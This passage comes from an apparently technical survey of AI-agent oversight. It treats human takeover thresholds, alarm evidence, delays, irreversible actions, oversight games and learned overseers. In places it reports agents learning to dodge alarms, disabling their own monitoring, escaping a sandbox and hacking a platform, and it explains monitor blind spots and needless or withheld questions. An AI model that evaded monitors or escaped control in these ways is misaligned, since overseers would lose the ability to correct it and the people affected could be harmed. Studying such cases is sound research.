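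The human judgements are a doubtful standard, though. Three people used the same instructions and marked 8, 6 and 15 of the actions, but no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent also solved the task, so it is unclear whether anybody needed to intervene. One run can't show how much people disagree in general, but it is a reason to judge overrides by their results, which branching measures, rather than by whether people would have chosen the same moment.

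A limit on the number of steps can also stop the wrong runs, even though it looks more objective. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) studied 347 runs of an agent that carried out everyday tasks such as coding and web research. The oversight system included a rule against runs of 12 steps or more. Deng switched off the rule after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs. Most failures happened early, so a long run was a sign that the agent had got past the point where it usually failed. Stopping these runs would have been worthwhile only if a failure did at least 37 times as much harm as a success did good.

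Deng found the opposite pattern in 2,000 public records of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs. Its unsuccessful runs averaged 30.1 steps, compared with 16.0 for successful ones. A step limit might save time there, but the averages don't show how many long runs would still have succeeded, or whether a person who took over at step 20 could have made the others succeed.

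## What if the overseer sees only part of the situation or acts late?

An overseer can rarely be certain that a project has gone wrong. Usually they have only indirect signs, such as a failed test or a monitor's warning, and these may come long after the first mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs in which several AI agents shared a task, and traced each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. That error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

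In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An overseer who noticed this evidence could have stepped in earlier. But Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often similar evidence turns up in runs that go well. An overseer needs both numbers to judge how much a warning proves. (Claude labelled the runs, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95.)

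### Replacing the hidden condition with a probability

The standard solution is to use the overseer's *belief state* in place of the hidden condition. If a project is either sound or astray, the belief state is a single number p, the probability that it is astray given everything the overseer has observed. In the earlier two-state example, a sound project earns 1 per step under the agent and an astray one loses 4, so the expected reward is 1 − 5p. The switching equation for mode A becomes

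$$V(p,A)=\max\big\{\,1-5p+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(p',A)],\;\;V(p,H)-K\,\big\},$$

where p′ is the belief after the next observation. Past alarms don't need their own place in the state, because they affect the decision only through p. (When errors trigger further errors, the error history has to stay in the state too.)

The decision depends on p because a takeover is worth more when the project has gone astray than when it is sound. Suppose K = 1, a human who takes over sees the true condition at once, and an overseer who waits learns it one step later. Taking over a sound project wastes two fees, a total of 2. Leaving a project that has gone astray with the agent for another step loses about 4.41. The overseer should therefore take over when 4.41p exceeds 2(1 − p), which means when p is above 31%.

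With more conditions, the problem quickly becomes too large to solve exactly. An overseer who distinguishes ten conditions and rounds each probability to the nearest percent has more than 4 trillion possible beliefs. Cleynen and colleagues note that the computation remains demanding even after such rounding. Their main example is a cancer patient whose test results are infrequent and noisy.

### How much does one alarm prove?

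Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per step of going astray, and a monitor's alarm is 20 times likelier when it is astray. If δ is the chance of going astray and L is how many times likelier the observation is in the astray condition, the overseer updates p in two stages:

$$q=p+(1-p)\,\delta,\qquad p'=\frac{qL}{qL+1-q}.$$

The first stage accounts for the chance that the agent has just gone astray, and the second applies Bayes' rule. If the overseer starts out certain that all is well, q is 1%. An alarm then raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, so p becomes about 17%. If the alarm goes off again at the next step, q is 17.6% and p rises to about 81%. An overseer with a 50% threshold therefore waits for the second alarm.

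A step without an alarm is also evidence about whether the agent has gone astray. Suppose the alarm goes off in 40% of steps when the agent is astray and 2% of steps when it isn't. A quiet step after the first alarm then lowers p, the probability that the agent is astray, from 17% to 12%. After a long run of quiet steps, p settles at about 1.6% rather than zero, because the agent could have gone astray without setting off the alarm. A single alarm then raises p to 35%.

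The calculation treats the two alarms as independent evidence. A monitor that flags a harmless folder name will probably flag it again at the next step, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence. An overseer who multiplied the odds by 20 for each alarm would take over a sound project.

### When should the overseer act on the evidence?

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a simple version of this problem in the early 1960s. An unobservable change happens at a random step θ, and the overseer chooses a stopping time τ at which to act. Acting too early is a false alarm and costs 1, and acting late costs λ per step of delay. The aim is to minimise

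$$\mathbb{P}(\tau<\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau-\theta)^+\big],$$

where the superscript + means that the delay counts as zero if the overseer acts early.

The overseer can't observe θ, but both terms can be rewritten using p. The chance of a false alarm is the average of 1 − p when the overseer acts. The expected delay is the sum of p over the steps before that, since p is the chance that the agent is already astray at each step. The objective therefore becomes

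$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,1-p_\tau+\lambda\sum_{t<\tau}p_t\Big],$$

which is an ordinary optimal stopping problem with p as its state. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same conversion in continuous time.

Shiryaev proved that it is optimal to act as soon as p reaches a fixed level b. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) explains that his theorem assumes the change is equally likely at every step until it happens and the observations are independent. The overseer also has to know how the observations are distributed before and after the change.

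Waiting one more step adds an average delay penalty of λp and lowers the chance of a false alarm by δ(1 − p), so the overseer should never act while p is below δ/(δ + λ). With δ = λ = 0.01, this minimum is 50%. The best threshold b may be higher, because the next observation may also clarify the situation.

Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that an overseer who acts only when p is at least b has a false alarm probability of at most 1 − b. To cap it at 5%, the overseer can set b to 95%, which in the example means waiting for a third consecutive alarm. This bound is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate p, and few teams know how often their agents go astray.

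### Oversight as impulse control on beliefs

Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee apply impulse control on beliefs to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). An agent has a risk index, such as leverage for a trading agent, and a hidden condition that is either benign or violating. The agent might start violating its limits after reading a malicious instruction. The overseer's state z consists of an estimate of the risk index and the probability π that the agent is in the violating condition.

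The overseer minimises expected discounted harm plus the cost of interventions. With h as the rate of harm, ρ as the discount rate and c(ξ) as the cost of intervention ξ, the equation is

$$\min\big\{\,h+\mathcal{L}v-\rho v,\;\;\mathcal{M}v-v\,\big\}=0,\qquad \mathcal{M}v(z)=\inf_{\xi}\{v(z+\xi)+c(\xi)\}.$$

(Nagaraj and Lee print ℒv and the second expression with the opposite signs and omit the discount term. Their signs don't fit a cost problem, in which v can never exceed ℳv.) The overseer has three kinds of intervention:

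- **Review** holds an action until a human confirms it.
- **Rollback** restores an earlier state.
- **Throttling** slows the agent down or restricts its tools.

One proposed rule is that the overseer should intervene when π, the probability of a violation, crosses a threshold, but the proposal doesn't include a solution to the underlying equation. In general, the threshold should depend on the risk index, since a 20% chance of a violation matters more when the agent is already close to its limit.

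A rollback in this model also resets the risk index without fixing the agent, which may immediately violate its limits again. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in real runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

#### Changes that the monitors don't register

Suppose every monitor counts a coding agent's deletions but none records what it deletes. If the agent makes the same number of deletions in the main codebase instead of a scratch branch, the signals stay the same. L is then 1, so the observations don't move the belief towards the boundary, however often the monitors check.

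Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the overseer never intervenes in such cases. This is true if the prior probability of a violation stays below the threshold. But if an agent has a 1% chance per step of going astray and never recovers, the probability that it has gone astray passes 50% after 69 steps, even if the overseer observes nothing. The overseer would then take over at a fixed time, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

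Adding similar monitors doesn't help with a blind spot, and correlated errors limit how much it reduces noise. If the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, averaging N of them leaves a fraction r + (1 − r)/N of a single monitor's error variance. With r = 0.5, four monitors leave 62.5%, five leave 60%, and adding more can never bring it below 50%. A monitor that reads a different source, such as the names of the deleted files, helps more than a fifth copy.

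### Why delay lowers the threshold

Suppose control passes to the overseer d steps after they order a takeover. Ordering it now instead of at the next step changes only who is in control d steps from now. The overseer should therefore base the decision on the probability that the agent will be astray by then, which is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − δ)^d, where p is the probability that it is astray now and δ is the chance per step of going astray. If δ is 1%, an overseer who would take over at 50% if takeovers were instant should order one at 39% if it takes 20 steps. This is a rule of thumb, because it ignores what the overseer could learn by waiting. If the trouble tends to pass without help, the expected probability falls over time and delay raises the threshold.

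The threshold can also fall because the harm gets worse. CuSum, a detection method that doesn't need to know δ, adds the logarithm of L to a running score at every step, resets the score to zero if it becomes negative, and signals a detection when the score reaches a fixed level. Halme and Koivunen describe a version for cases where each further step of delay does β times as much harm as the last. It also adds log β at every step, so the score reaches the fixed level with less evidence. In the example, an alarm adds 3.0 to the score and a quiet step subtracts 0.49. If the harm from each further step doubles every ten steps, a quiet step subtracts only 0.42.

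Bayraktar and Egami, in *The Effects of Implementation Delay on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculate the effect of delay for a central bank whose costs grow with the square of the exchange rate. The rate has no trend, but a rise during the delay costs the bank more than an equal fall saves. A delay of one time unit lowers the level at which the bank should intervene from 12.26 to 12.18. The same calculation with a delay of ten gives about 11.4, so even a long delay has a modest effect when the rate has no trend.

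When the agent is steadily heading for trouble, delay matters much more. Nagaraj and Lee compare the time to detect and react with the *escape time*, which is how long a violating agent takes to reach its limit. The average detection time is

$$\Delta\Big(\frac12+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathcal{D}}\Big),$$

where Δ is the interval between checks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms and 𝒟 is the average evidence per check. For a coding agent they assume Δ = 1 second, α = 0.01 and 𝒟 = 0.1, which gives about 47 seconds including the reaction. The escape time is 100 seconds, so the overseer usually succeeds. With checks more than 2.1 seconds apart, detection and reaction would take longer than the escape.

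Under their formula, the chance of escape rises steeply near that point. If the risk index also fluctuates with a volatility of 0.1, an agent escapes a 47-second response less than 0.01% of the time, a 100-second response 54% of the time and a 150-second response 98% of the time. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures show how abruptly oversight can fail but not the response time at which it would fail for a real agent.

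A long delay also limits how often the overseer can act. *Optimal stochastic impulse control problem with delay* (2026) proves that an optimal strategy exists when every intervention takes effect after a fixed delay and the controller chooses its size only then. This suits a human overseer who decides what to repair after reading the log. With a 30-minute delay, the model allows at most 16 interventions in an eight-hour day.

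### How quickly do people step in?

Direct measurements of how long people take to notice a problem and regain control of a software agent are hard to find, but related figures give an idea of the timescales. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before stopping. Most turns would therefore end before someone who needs a minute could react, although the longest 0.1% last more than 45 minutes. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

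In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks. People were in control for an average of 24 seconds per standard task and 14 seconds per task they chose themselves, or about 15 seconds per human action. These times suggest that a web takeover can be quick when the person is already watching, but they don't include the time it took to notice the problem.

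Reviews after the work is done take longer. Amplifying's *Autonomy and trust* looked at 230 coding-agent pull requests that projects accepted in May and June 2026. The median time to acceptance ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. Time to acceptance is a poor measure of review time, since 44% of the requests had no human reviewer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and sends suspicious cases to people.

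The slowest responses were in incidents at OpenAI. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox in September. The kill switch failed, according to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026). Earlier, an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face had been free for a week before the company noticed, according to a Reuters report covered in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). These are extreme cases, but they show that an overseer can't assume it will take control within seconds of deciding to, or that it will decide soon after the problem starts.

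### Acts that no takeover can undo

Once an agent has deleted a database that has no backup, a human can do little more than the agent to get it back. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't reduce the chance of such an event at all. If irreversible acts happen at rate Λ, the chance of at least one in time T is

$$1-e^{-\Lambda T}$$

under every oversight policy. Their illustrative coding agent commits one a day on average, which makes the chance 28% over eight hours.

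Study 6 simulated this with different numbers of monitors, detection thresholds, checking schedules and levels of authority for the overseer. The chance of catastrophe varied by at most 0.004. Changing Λ instead gave results within 0.003 of the formula. The chance of leaving the safe range in a reversible way did depend on the detection delay and the overseer's authority. The simulation drew the timing of catastrophes independently of everything the overseer did, so the nearly constant chance of catastrophe is not evidence about real oversight.

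The theorem makes the same assumption, but a takeover violates it, because the agent can't delete the database once the overseer has control. Suppose an agent runs the destructive command only after it goes astray, with a 1% chance at each step. If the overseer takes over ten steps after the agent goes astray, the chance that the agent has already run the command is about 10%, compared with 63% after 100 steps. Taking over early therefore reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, and it doesn't help if the destructive command is the first sign of trouble.

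In that case, the overseer has to act before the command takes effect. They can remove the agent's permission to run it, require approval, or hold the command long enough for someone to cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee note that the holding time must exceed the time needed to detect the problem and react. For example, if the system holds a deletion for ten minutes, a monitor that reports after 30 minutes is too late to help stop it.

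*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) likewise proposes pausing agents before consequential decisions take effect, but accepts that later review can sometimes provide meaningful oversight without slowing the agent. Mistakes in actions that need review beforehand can do far more damage than mistakes in actions that can be reviewed later. Suppose a review takes five minutes and catches 90% of bad deletions, each of which would destroy 500 hours of work. The review is worthwhile if the deletion has more than a 1 in 5,400 chance of being bad. An overseer who waited until the agent was 50% likely to have gone astray would let through almost every deletion worth reviewing.

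Such reviews may be infrequent. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude judged each call individually, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps. Guo and colleagues found that users sometimes took this kind of precaution by stopping an agent before it had made any mistake, especially when a mistake would be unrecoverable and earlier errors had already forced them to repeat the task.

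## What if the agent and the human respond to the rule?

So far, the agent and the human have behaved the same way whatever rule the overseer chose. If either changes their behaviour in response to the rule, the rule that was best before may work poorly.

In the earlier example, the monitor's alarm goes off in 40% of steps when the agent is astray and 2% when it isn't. If developers keep training the agent and penalise it for every override, it may learn to avoid whatever sets off the alarm without learning to stay on course. The alarm would then go off in 2% of steps either way. An overseer who still used the old rates would take every quiet step as evidence that the agent was on course. Apart from false alarms, their estimate of the probability that it was astray would stay low while the true probability kept rising. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)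 describes a real case in which agents affected the signal their overseer relied on.

The human may also depart from the rule. In the two-state example, the best rule is worth 7.19 if the human takes over as soon as the project goes astray. If they wait five steps to be sure, the value falls to −3.90. Giving them the project at the start and leaving it with them would be worth −1, so the agent shouldn't have the project at all if the human will wait that long.

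Game theory deals with such cases by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An override rule in equilibrium is a best response to the behaviour that accompanies it. But an equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, and a game can have several. (DESTA's theorems hold the Task Agent fixed, so they don't establish an equilibrium.)

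### An agent that chooses when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that the human can override only if it asks for oversight. At each step, the agent chooses whether to *play* (carry out its proposed action) or *ask*, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati restricted overrides this way to represent settings where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive, and to find out what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

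In their main version, both players receive the same reward. In one experiment it subtracts 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for each question and 0.1 each time the human oversees. When the proposed action is unsafe, the immediate rewards are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both ask-and-oversee and play-and-trust are equilibria of this single decision. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 without changing the outcome, and if the agent never asks, overseeing wastes effort. Proving that the players will learn an equilibrium therefore doesn't prove that they will learn the safe one. The large penalty for harm helps, because it makes asking worthwhile once the human oversees more than one decision in 500. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 50, the human would have to oversee more than one in five.

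#### When more autonomy can't hurt the human

The main theorem has two conditions. One is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means there is a function Φ of both policies such that, when one player changes policy alone, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's value can then be written as

$$V^H=\Phi(\pi_A,\pi_H)+U^H(\pi_A),$$

where π_A and π_H are the two policies and U^H is the part of the human's value that their own choices can't affect. The other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that U^H never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state.

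Under these conditions, if switching from asking to playing in one state doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's value either. The agent's value changes by the same amount as Φ, so Φ doesn't fall. The human's value changes by that amount plus the change in U^H, which isn't negative. The result could fail if the human liked being asked because it kept them informed. For example, the agent might gain 1 by asking less while U^H fell by 3, leaving the human worse off by 2.

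Identical rewards satisfy both conditions, but they make the theorem nearly trivial, because anything that raises one player's value then raises the other's. Developers can give both players the same reward in training, but the agent may still learn to pursue something else. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared one at every step, the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 4, which is 40 times the penalty for a question.

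Another theorem assumes that some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action. In whichever such pair uses the least oversight, neither player can reduce oversight alone without risking an unsafe action. To use this result, somebody has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each state, which is much of the difficulty with a coding agent.

#### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, and both intervention rates were about 28%.

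The second used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a collection of simulated assistant tasks with risky gaps in the instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to place a first trade but doesn't give an amount or say whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human learned to oversee in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. If their lapses were independent, about 2.4% of tasks with three risky states would still have at least one risky state without oversight.

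No person took part in the experiment. The researchers labelled states as risky or safe in advance, and both models learned from rewards based on those labels. The result is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate without communicating, but weak evidence that they would recognise a danger nobody had labelled.

### When is a question worth its cost?

In the Oversight Game, both players see the same state. But an agent that has just read a codebase may know more than the human about its proposed change, while the human knows better which outcomes matter. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses the case where each side has information the other lacks. Its main results concern a single decision, which makes exact answers possible.

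Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the grab worth

$$0.7\times430-0.3\times840=+49.$$

A question reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence, they will still expect to gain 49 from the grab and will let it go ahead. The robot therefore has no reason to ask, and the stack will probably fall.

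The outcome changes if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator then stops the grab and avoids a loss of 840. The robot doesn't know the operator's priorities, so let b be its probability that this operator would want to stop a hazardous grab. Asking is worthwhile if

$$b>\frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{harm}-\text{cost of overseeing}}=\frac{100}{840}\approx0.12,$$

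where overseeing is free in the example. At b = 0.5, this understanding is worth an average of 96 per proposal.

The operator's 30% estimate doesn't affect this threshold, because the operator learns of the hazard from the question itself. Without the shared understanding, the operator ignores questions unless their own estimate of the hazard is above 34%, so a robot with a good safety record would have its warnings ignored more often than one with a bad record.

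If the same hazard persists, the operator can learn from accidents. In the example, one grab is always enough to push their estimate above 34%, but a grab costs 840 on average. The robot can also ask when it expects to be ignored, so that the operator will intervene next time. Tong shows that if b exceeds 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 when γ = 0.9, this is better than never asking. The comparison leaves out waiting for the operator to learn from an accident, so it doesn't show that asking early is the best policy. It also assumes that the robot shares the operator's goals, whereas a robot rewarded for speed might stay silent.

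#### Questions that carry no information

A question works as a warning only if the agent seldom asks about safe actions. Suppose Tong's robot asks about every hazardous grab and also about a fraction u of the safe ones. After a question, the operator should put the chance of a hazard at

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7u}.$$

The chance that a grab is hazardous when the agent asks about it falls below 34% once u, the share of safe grabs it asks about needlessly, exceeds 84%. The operator should then ignore the questions. If only 5% of grabs were hazardous, the questions would become useless once the agent asked about just over 10% of the safe ones.

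Some models ask far more often than that. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave small open models requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there was only one such draft. Four models asked a needless question on 82% to 93% of clear requests, and a fifth model did so on about 36%. These rates aren't typical, because the researchers had screened 13 model families and kept only those that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. They used a fixed rule, which human annotators checked, to identify needless questions.

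In four of the five models, the internal activity already distinguished clear requests from ambiguous ones, so a better ambiguity detector would probably not have helped. An instruction in the prompt increased the overseer's simulated workload. Directly adjusting the internal activity when a model was about to ask a needless question removed most of that workload, and the models still asked when the request was ambiguous. Earlier, three models had often repeated questions that the user had already answered, but they stopped when the software showed them their own previous question.

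Frequent questions also lead to approval fatigue. The vendor blog Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. Longer sessions are also more tiring, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop. An overseer who measured the 17% and then made the agent ask about everything would get less protection than expected, and would also lose time while each question waited for a reviewer.

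Asking the human fewer, larger questions may work better. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, since a user may reject a plan because they want something different.

### Takeovers that can fail

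A human who can override without being asked may still fail to get control. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model where the human and a machine have the same costs. While the machine is in control, the human can leave it there or try to override it, which costs *h* and works with probability *p*. The two can also agree to a handoff, which always works but adds a cost of *a* for the machine's part.

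If G is the future cost that human control would avoid, the attempted override gains pG − h on average and the agreed handoff gains G − h − a. An override is therefore better than doing nothing when G is at least h/p, and better than an agreed handoff when G is at most a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

$$p\ge\frac{h}{h+a}.$$

With h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, this minimum is 0.636. At p = 0.7, the human should leave the machine in control when G is below 0.5, override when G is between 0.5 and 0.67, and arrange a handoff when G is above 0.67. In a 40-step simulation, overrides were optimal only when p was at least about 0.68, because G never fell within the narrower override range at lower values of p. At p = 0.9, overrides were optimal in 32 of the 40 steps.

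When p is below the minimum, the printed rule calls for a handoff whenever G exceeds a/(1 − p), even if G doesn't cover both fees. At p = 0.4, the team would incur 0.55 in fees for a handoff that might save only 0.34. The correct rule in this range is to hand off when G exceeds h + a and otherwise leave the machine in control.

The minimum also depends on whether the agent cooperates. If it won't agree to a handoff, the human should try to override whenever G exceeds h/p, even if the chance of success is low. At p = 0.4, that means whenever G exceeds 0.875. A low p is still a reason to fix the stop button.

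Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated a car staying in its lane, with p = 0.6. Their measure is a bound on the cost from any starting position.

| Policy | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 270.2 |
| Control changes at fixed intervals | 230.2 |
| Human always in control | 222.5 |
| Flip-Team, machine starts | 219.8 |

Flip-Team's cost is 19% lower than the machine's but only 1% lower than the human's, so nearly all of the improvement over the machine comes from having the human drive. The minimum p for this car is 0.667, so the gap in the printed rule applies here and the policy may not be quite optimal.

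#### When p is the human's willingness to act

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* uses the same equations, but defines p as the human's propensity to override. A distracted human has a low p, which raises the threshold h/p. This definition of p fits the formula poorly, because the formula subtracts h even when the human does not take over. If h is subtracted only when the human takes over, the expected gain is p(G − h), and the override is worthwhile whenever G exceeds h, regardless of p.

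The paper proposes estimating p by counting how often people override the machine when it is in control and hasn't asked for a handoff. But people also override less when the machine is doing well, so a low count might lead a team to send alerts to operators who were watching carefully and had no reason to step in.

In the paper's simulation, a small drone descends to a target height while the human's p changes from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The minimum p is 0.6, so the human is likely enough to override only in the middle stage. The optimised policy had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for permanent human control and 45.6 for permanent machine control. (The conclusion claims savings of 35% and 47%, but these figures give 6% and 11%.)

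One rule gave the human control when the tracking error rose above 1 and returned control to the agent when the error fell below 1. Its cost was 55.3, higher than that of never switching. The paper attributes this to unnecessary switches, but the rule averaged 0.92 switches per run, while the optimised policy averaged 1.8. The timing of the switches must therefore have mattered more than their number.

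Both models are less strategic than they look because the players share costs. As Banik and Hovakimyan note, the game is equivalent to a Markov decision process, because the best joint policy is automatically an equilibrium. Neither paper covers a machine that gains by keeping control.

### What makes people take over?

Many simulations assume that a person steps in when the agent's latest action is bad enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms in 24 training runs, using a separately trained value function to score the robot's actions. When people took over, the robot's action was on average about as close in value to the best available one as at other times. But recent progress was different, as the value of the situation had usually been flat or falling over the preceding steps.

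Their model of the human therefore makes a takeover likely when

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta,$$

where V* is the value under a well-trained policy, k is the number of steps the person looks back and δ is the smallest progress they accept. When the researchers used this model in place of people to compare six learning methods, it ranked the methods in the same order as real users did. Six methods and a handful of users make this a small test.

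If people take over when the agent stalls, they do so some time after the trouble starts, like the human who waits five steps in the two-state example. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that keeps missing a peg, but responding to stalls gives no protection against a coding agent that makes good progress until it deletes a database. The overseer's model also needs to include recent progress in the state.

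People's corrections were worse than their own demonstrations and worse than the actions the trained robot preferred. Some of this difference may come from people using another workable method, such as grasping an object from the other side. A switching model that treats the human as an expert will overestimate the benefit of a takeover and recommend it too often. The human may also hand control back partway through a solution that the robot wouldn't have chosen.

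Users of coding agents change how they oversee as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubles, to over 40%, after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, probably because they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, while new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default setting in these data, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing their settings. Estimating p from interruptions alone could make new users look inattentive when many of them were approving every step.

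The agent also stops itself. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code pauses for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. In practice, oversight of this agent combines the two models, because the agent asks for clarification and a human can also step in without being asked.

Takeovers can also change the agent, if developers train it on them. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave their robots a bonus for every step under human control, so that the robots would explore what people had shown them. With an ordinary learning method, that bonus would also raise the estimated value of the steps just before a takeover, and the robot would learn to get stuck so that a person would rescue it. The researchers prevented this by using a second value function, which excluded the bonus, to estimate the value of what happens after each step. When they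 removed this safeguard, success rates fell as the bonus grew.

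## Which guarantees hold when the overseer is a trained model?

A learned overseer gets its override rule, risk score or value estimates from training data. It might be a neural network that estimates the value of a takeover, or a list of warning signs that an algorithm found in old logs. The main theorems about switching concern exact values, or values that an algorithm reaches only after unlimited training, so none of them fully covers a trained overseer.

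| What is proved | What it assumes | What a trained overseer can check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** a function that satisfies the switching equation is the true value function, and its rule is optimal | Known probabilities, and an exact solution in every state | How nearly its estimates satisfy the equation in states it can simulate | That they come close in states nobody has simulated |
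| **Value error:** if every estimate is within ε, the rule loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) | The same ε in every state | An upper limit on ε, given a good simulator | The size of ε for a real project |
| **Q-learning convergence:** the estimates eventually reach the true values | Endless trials of every action in every state, and an agent that doesn't change | How often it has tried each action | The error when training stops |
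| **Regret:** the average loss per step shrinks towards zero | A finite list of states, known costs and an agent that doesn't change | The number of steps and observations so far | That no disaster happens during learning |
| **Linear approximation:** the average error is at most 7.1 times the smallest possible (for γ = 0.99) | Fixed long-run frequencies for all states | How often each kind of state comes up | The error in any one rare state, and the bound itself, because the published proof has a gap |
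| **False alarms:** the overseer rarely stops a run that would have succeeded | Future runs that resemble the training runs, and a stable learning method | The false-alarm rate on complete runs | That it catches most failures, or that stopping a run helps |

### From a wrong value to a wrong decision

The verification theorem needs a function that satisfies the switching equation exactly, and a network trained on data won't provide one. Suppose its estimate W is within ε of the true value V in every state and mode. The overseer compares two options, counting a switch and the step after it as one move:

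$$\underbrace{r(s,m)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s',m)]}_{\text{leave control where it is}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{r(s,m')-K+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s',m')]}_{\text{switch}}$$

W enters each option only as the value of the next state, multiplied by γ, so each total is off by at most γε. The overseer prefers the worse option only if these errors outweigh the true difference between the two, so that difference is at most 2γε. If the overseer makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to

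$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.98. If each step earns between 0 and 1, no rule can be worth more than 100, so the overseer loses at most about 2% of the maximum. But if the estimates can be off by 1, which is only 1% of that range, the limit is 198 and guarantees nothing. (An overseer that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn the value of each option directly. The factor γ then no longer shrinks the errors, and the limit for ε = 0.01 is 2.)

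The formula can also greatly overstate the possible loss. In the two-state example, where γ is 0.9, the closest decision is whether to hand back a sound project, and its two options differ by 0.62. Errors of up to 0.34 can't reverse that decision or any other. An overseer with errors that large would still follow the best rule and lose nothing, although the formula allows a loss of 6.1. The options differ by 4.41 in the decision to take over an astray project, so errors of up to 2.4 wouldn't reverse it.

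We can't measure ε directly, because that would require the true values, but we can measure how far W is from satisfying the switching equation. Suppose W differs from the better of its two options by at most δ in every state. Then W + δ/(1 − γ) satisfies the inequalities in the verification theorem, so no policy can earn more than that. Choosing the better option according to W earns at least W − δ/(1 − γ), so it comes within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.

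This check uses only W and the probabilities, so a team with a good simulator can run it on every state it can simulate. But a coding project has too many states to list, and the limit fails if a single reachable state has a much larger δ.

### How long does learning take?

Mguni and colleagues' convergence theorem for LICRA's version of Q-learning requires learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as a rate of 1/n at the nth update. The paper leaves out the squares in the second condition, so the two conditions as printed contradict each other.

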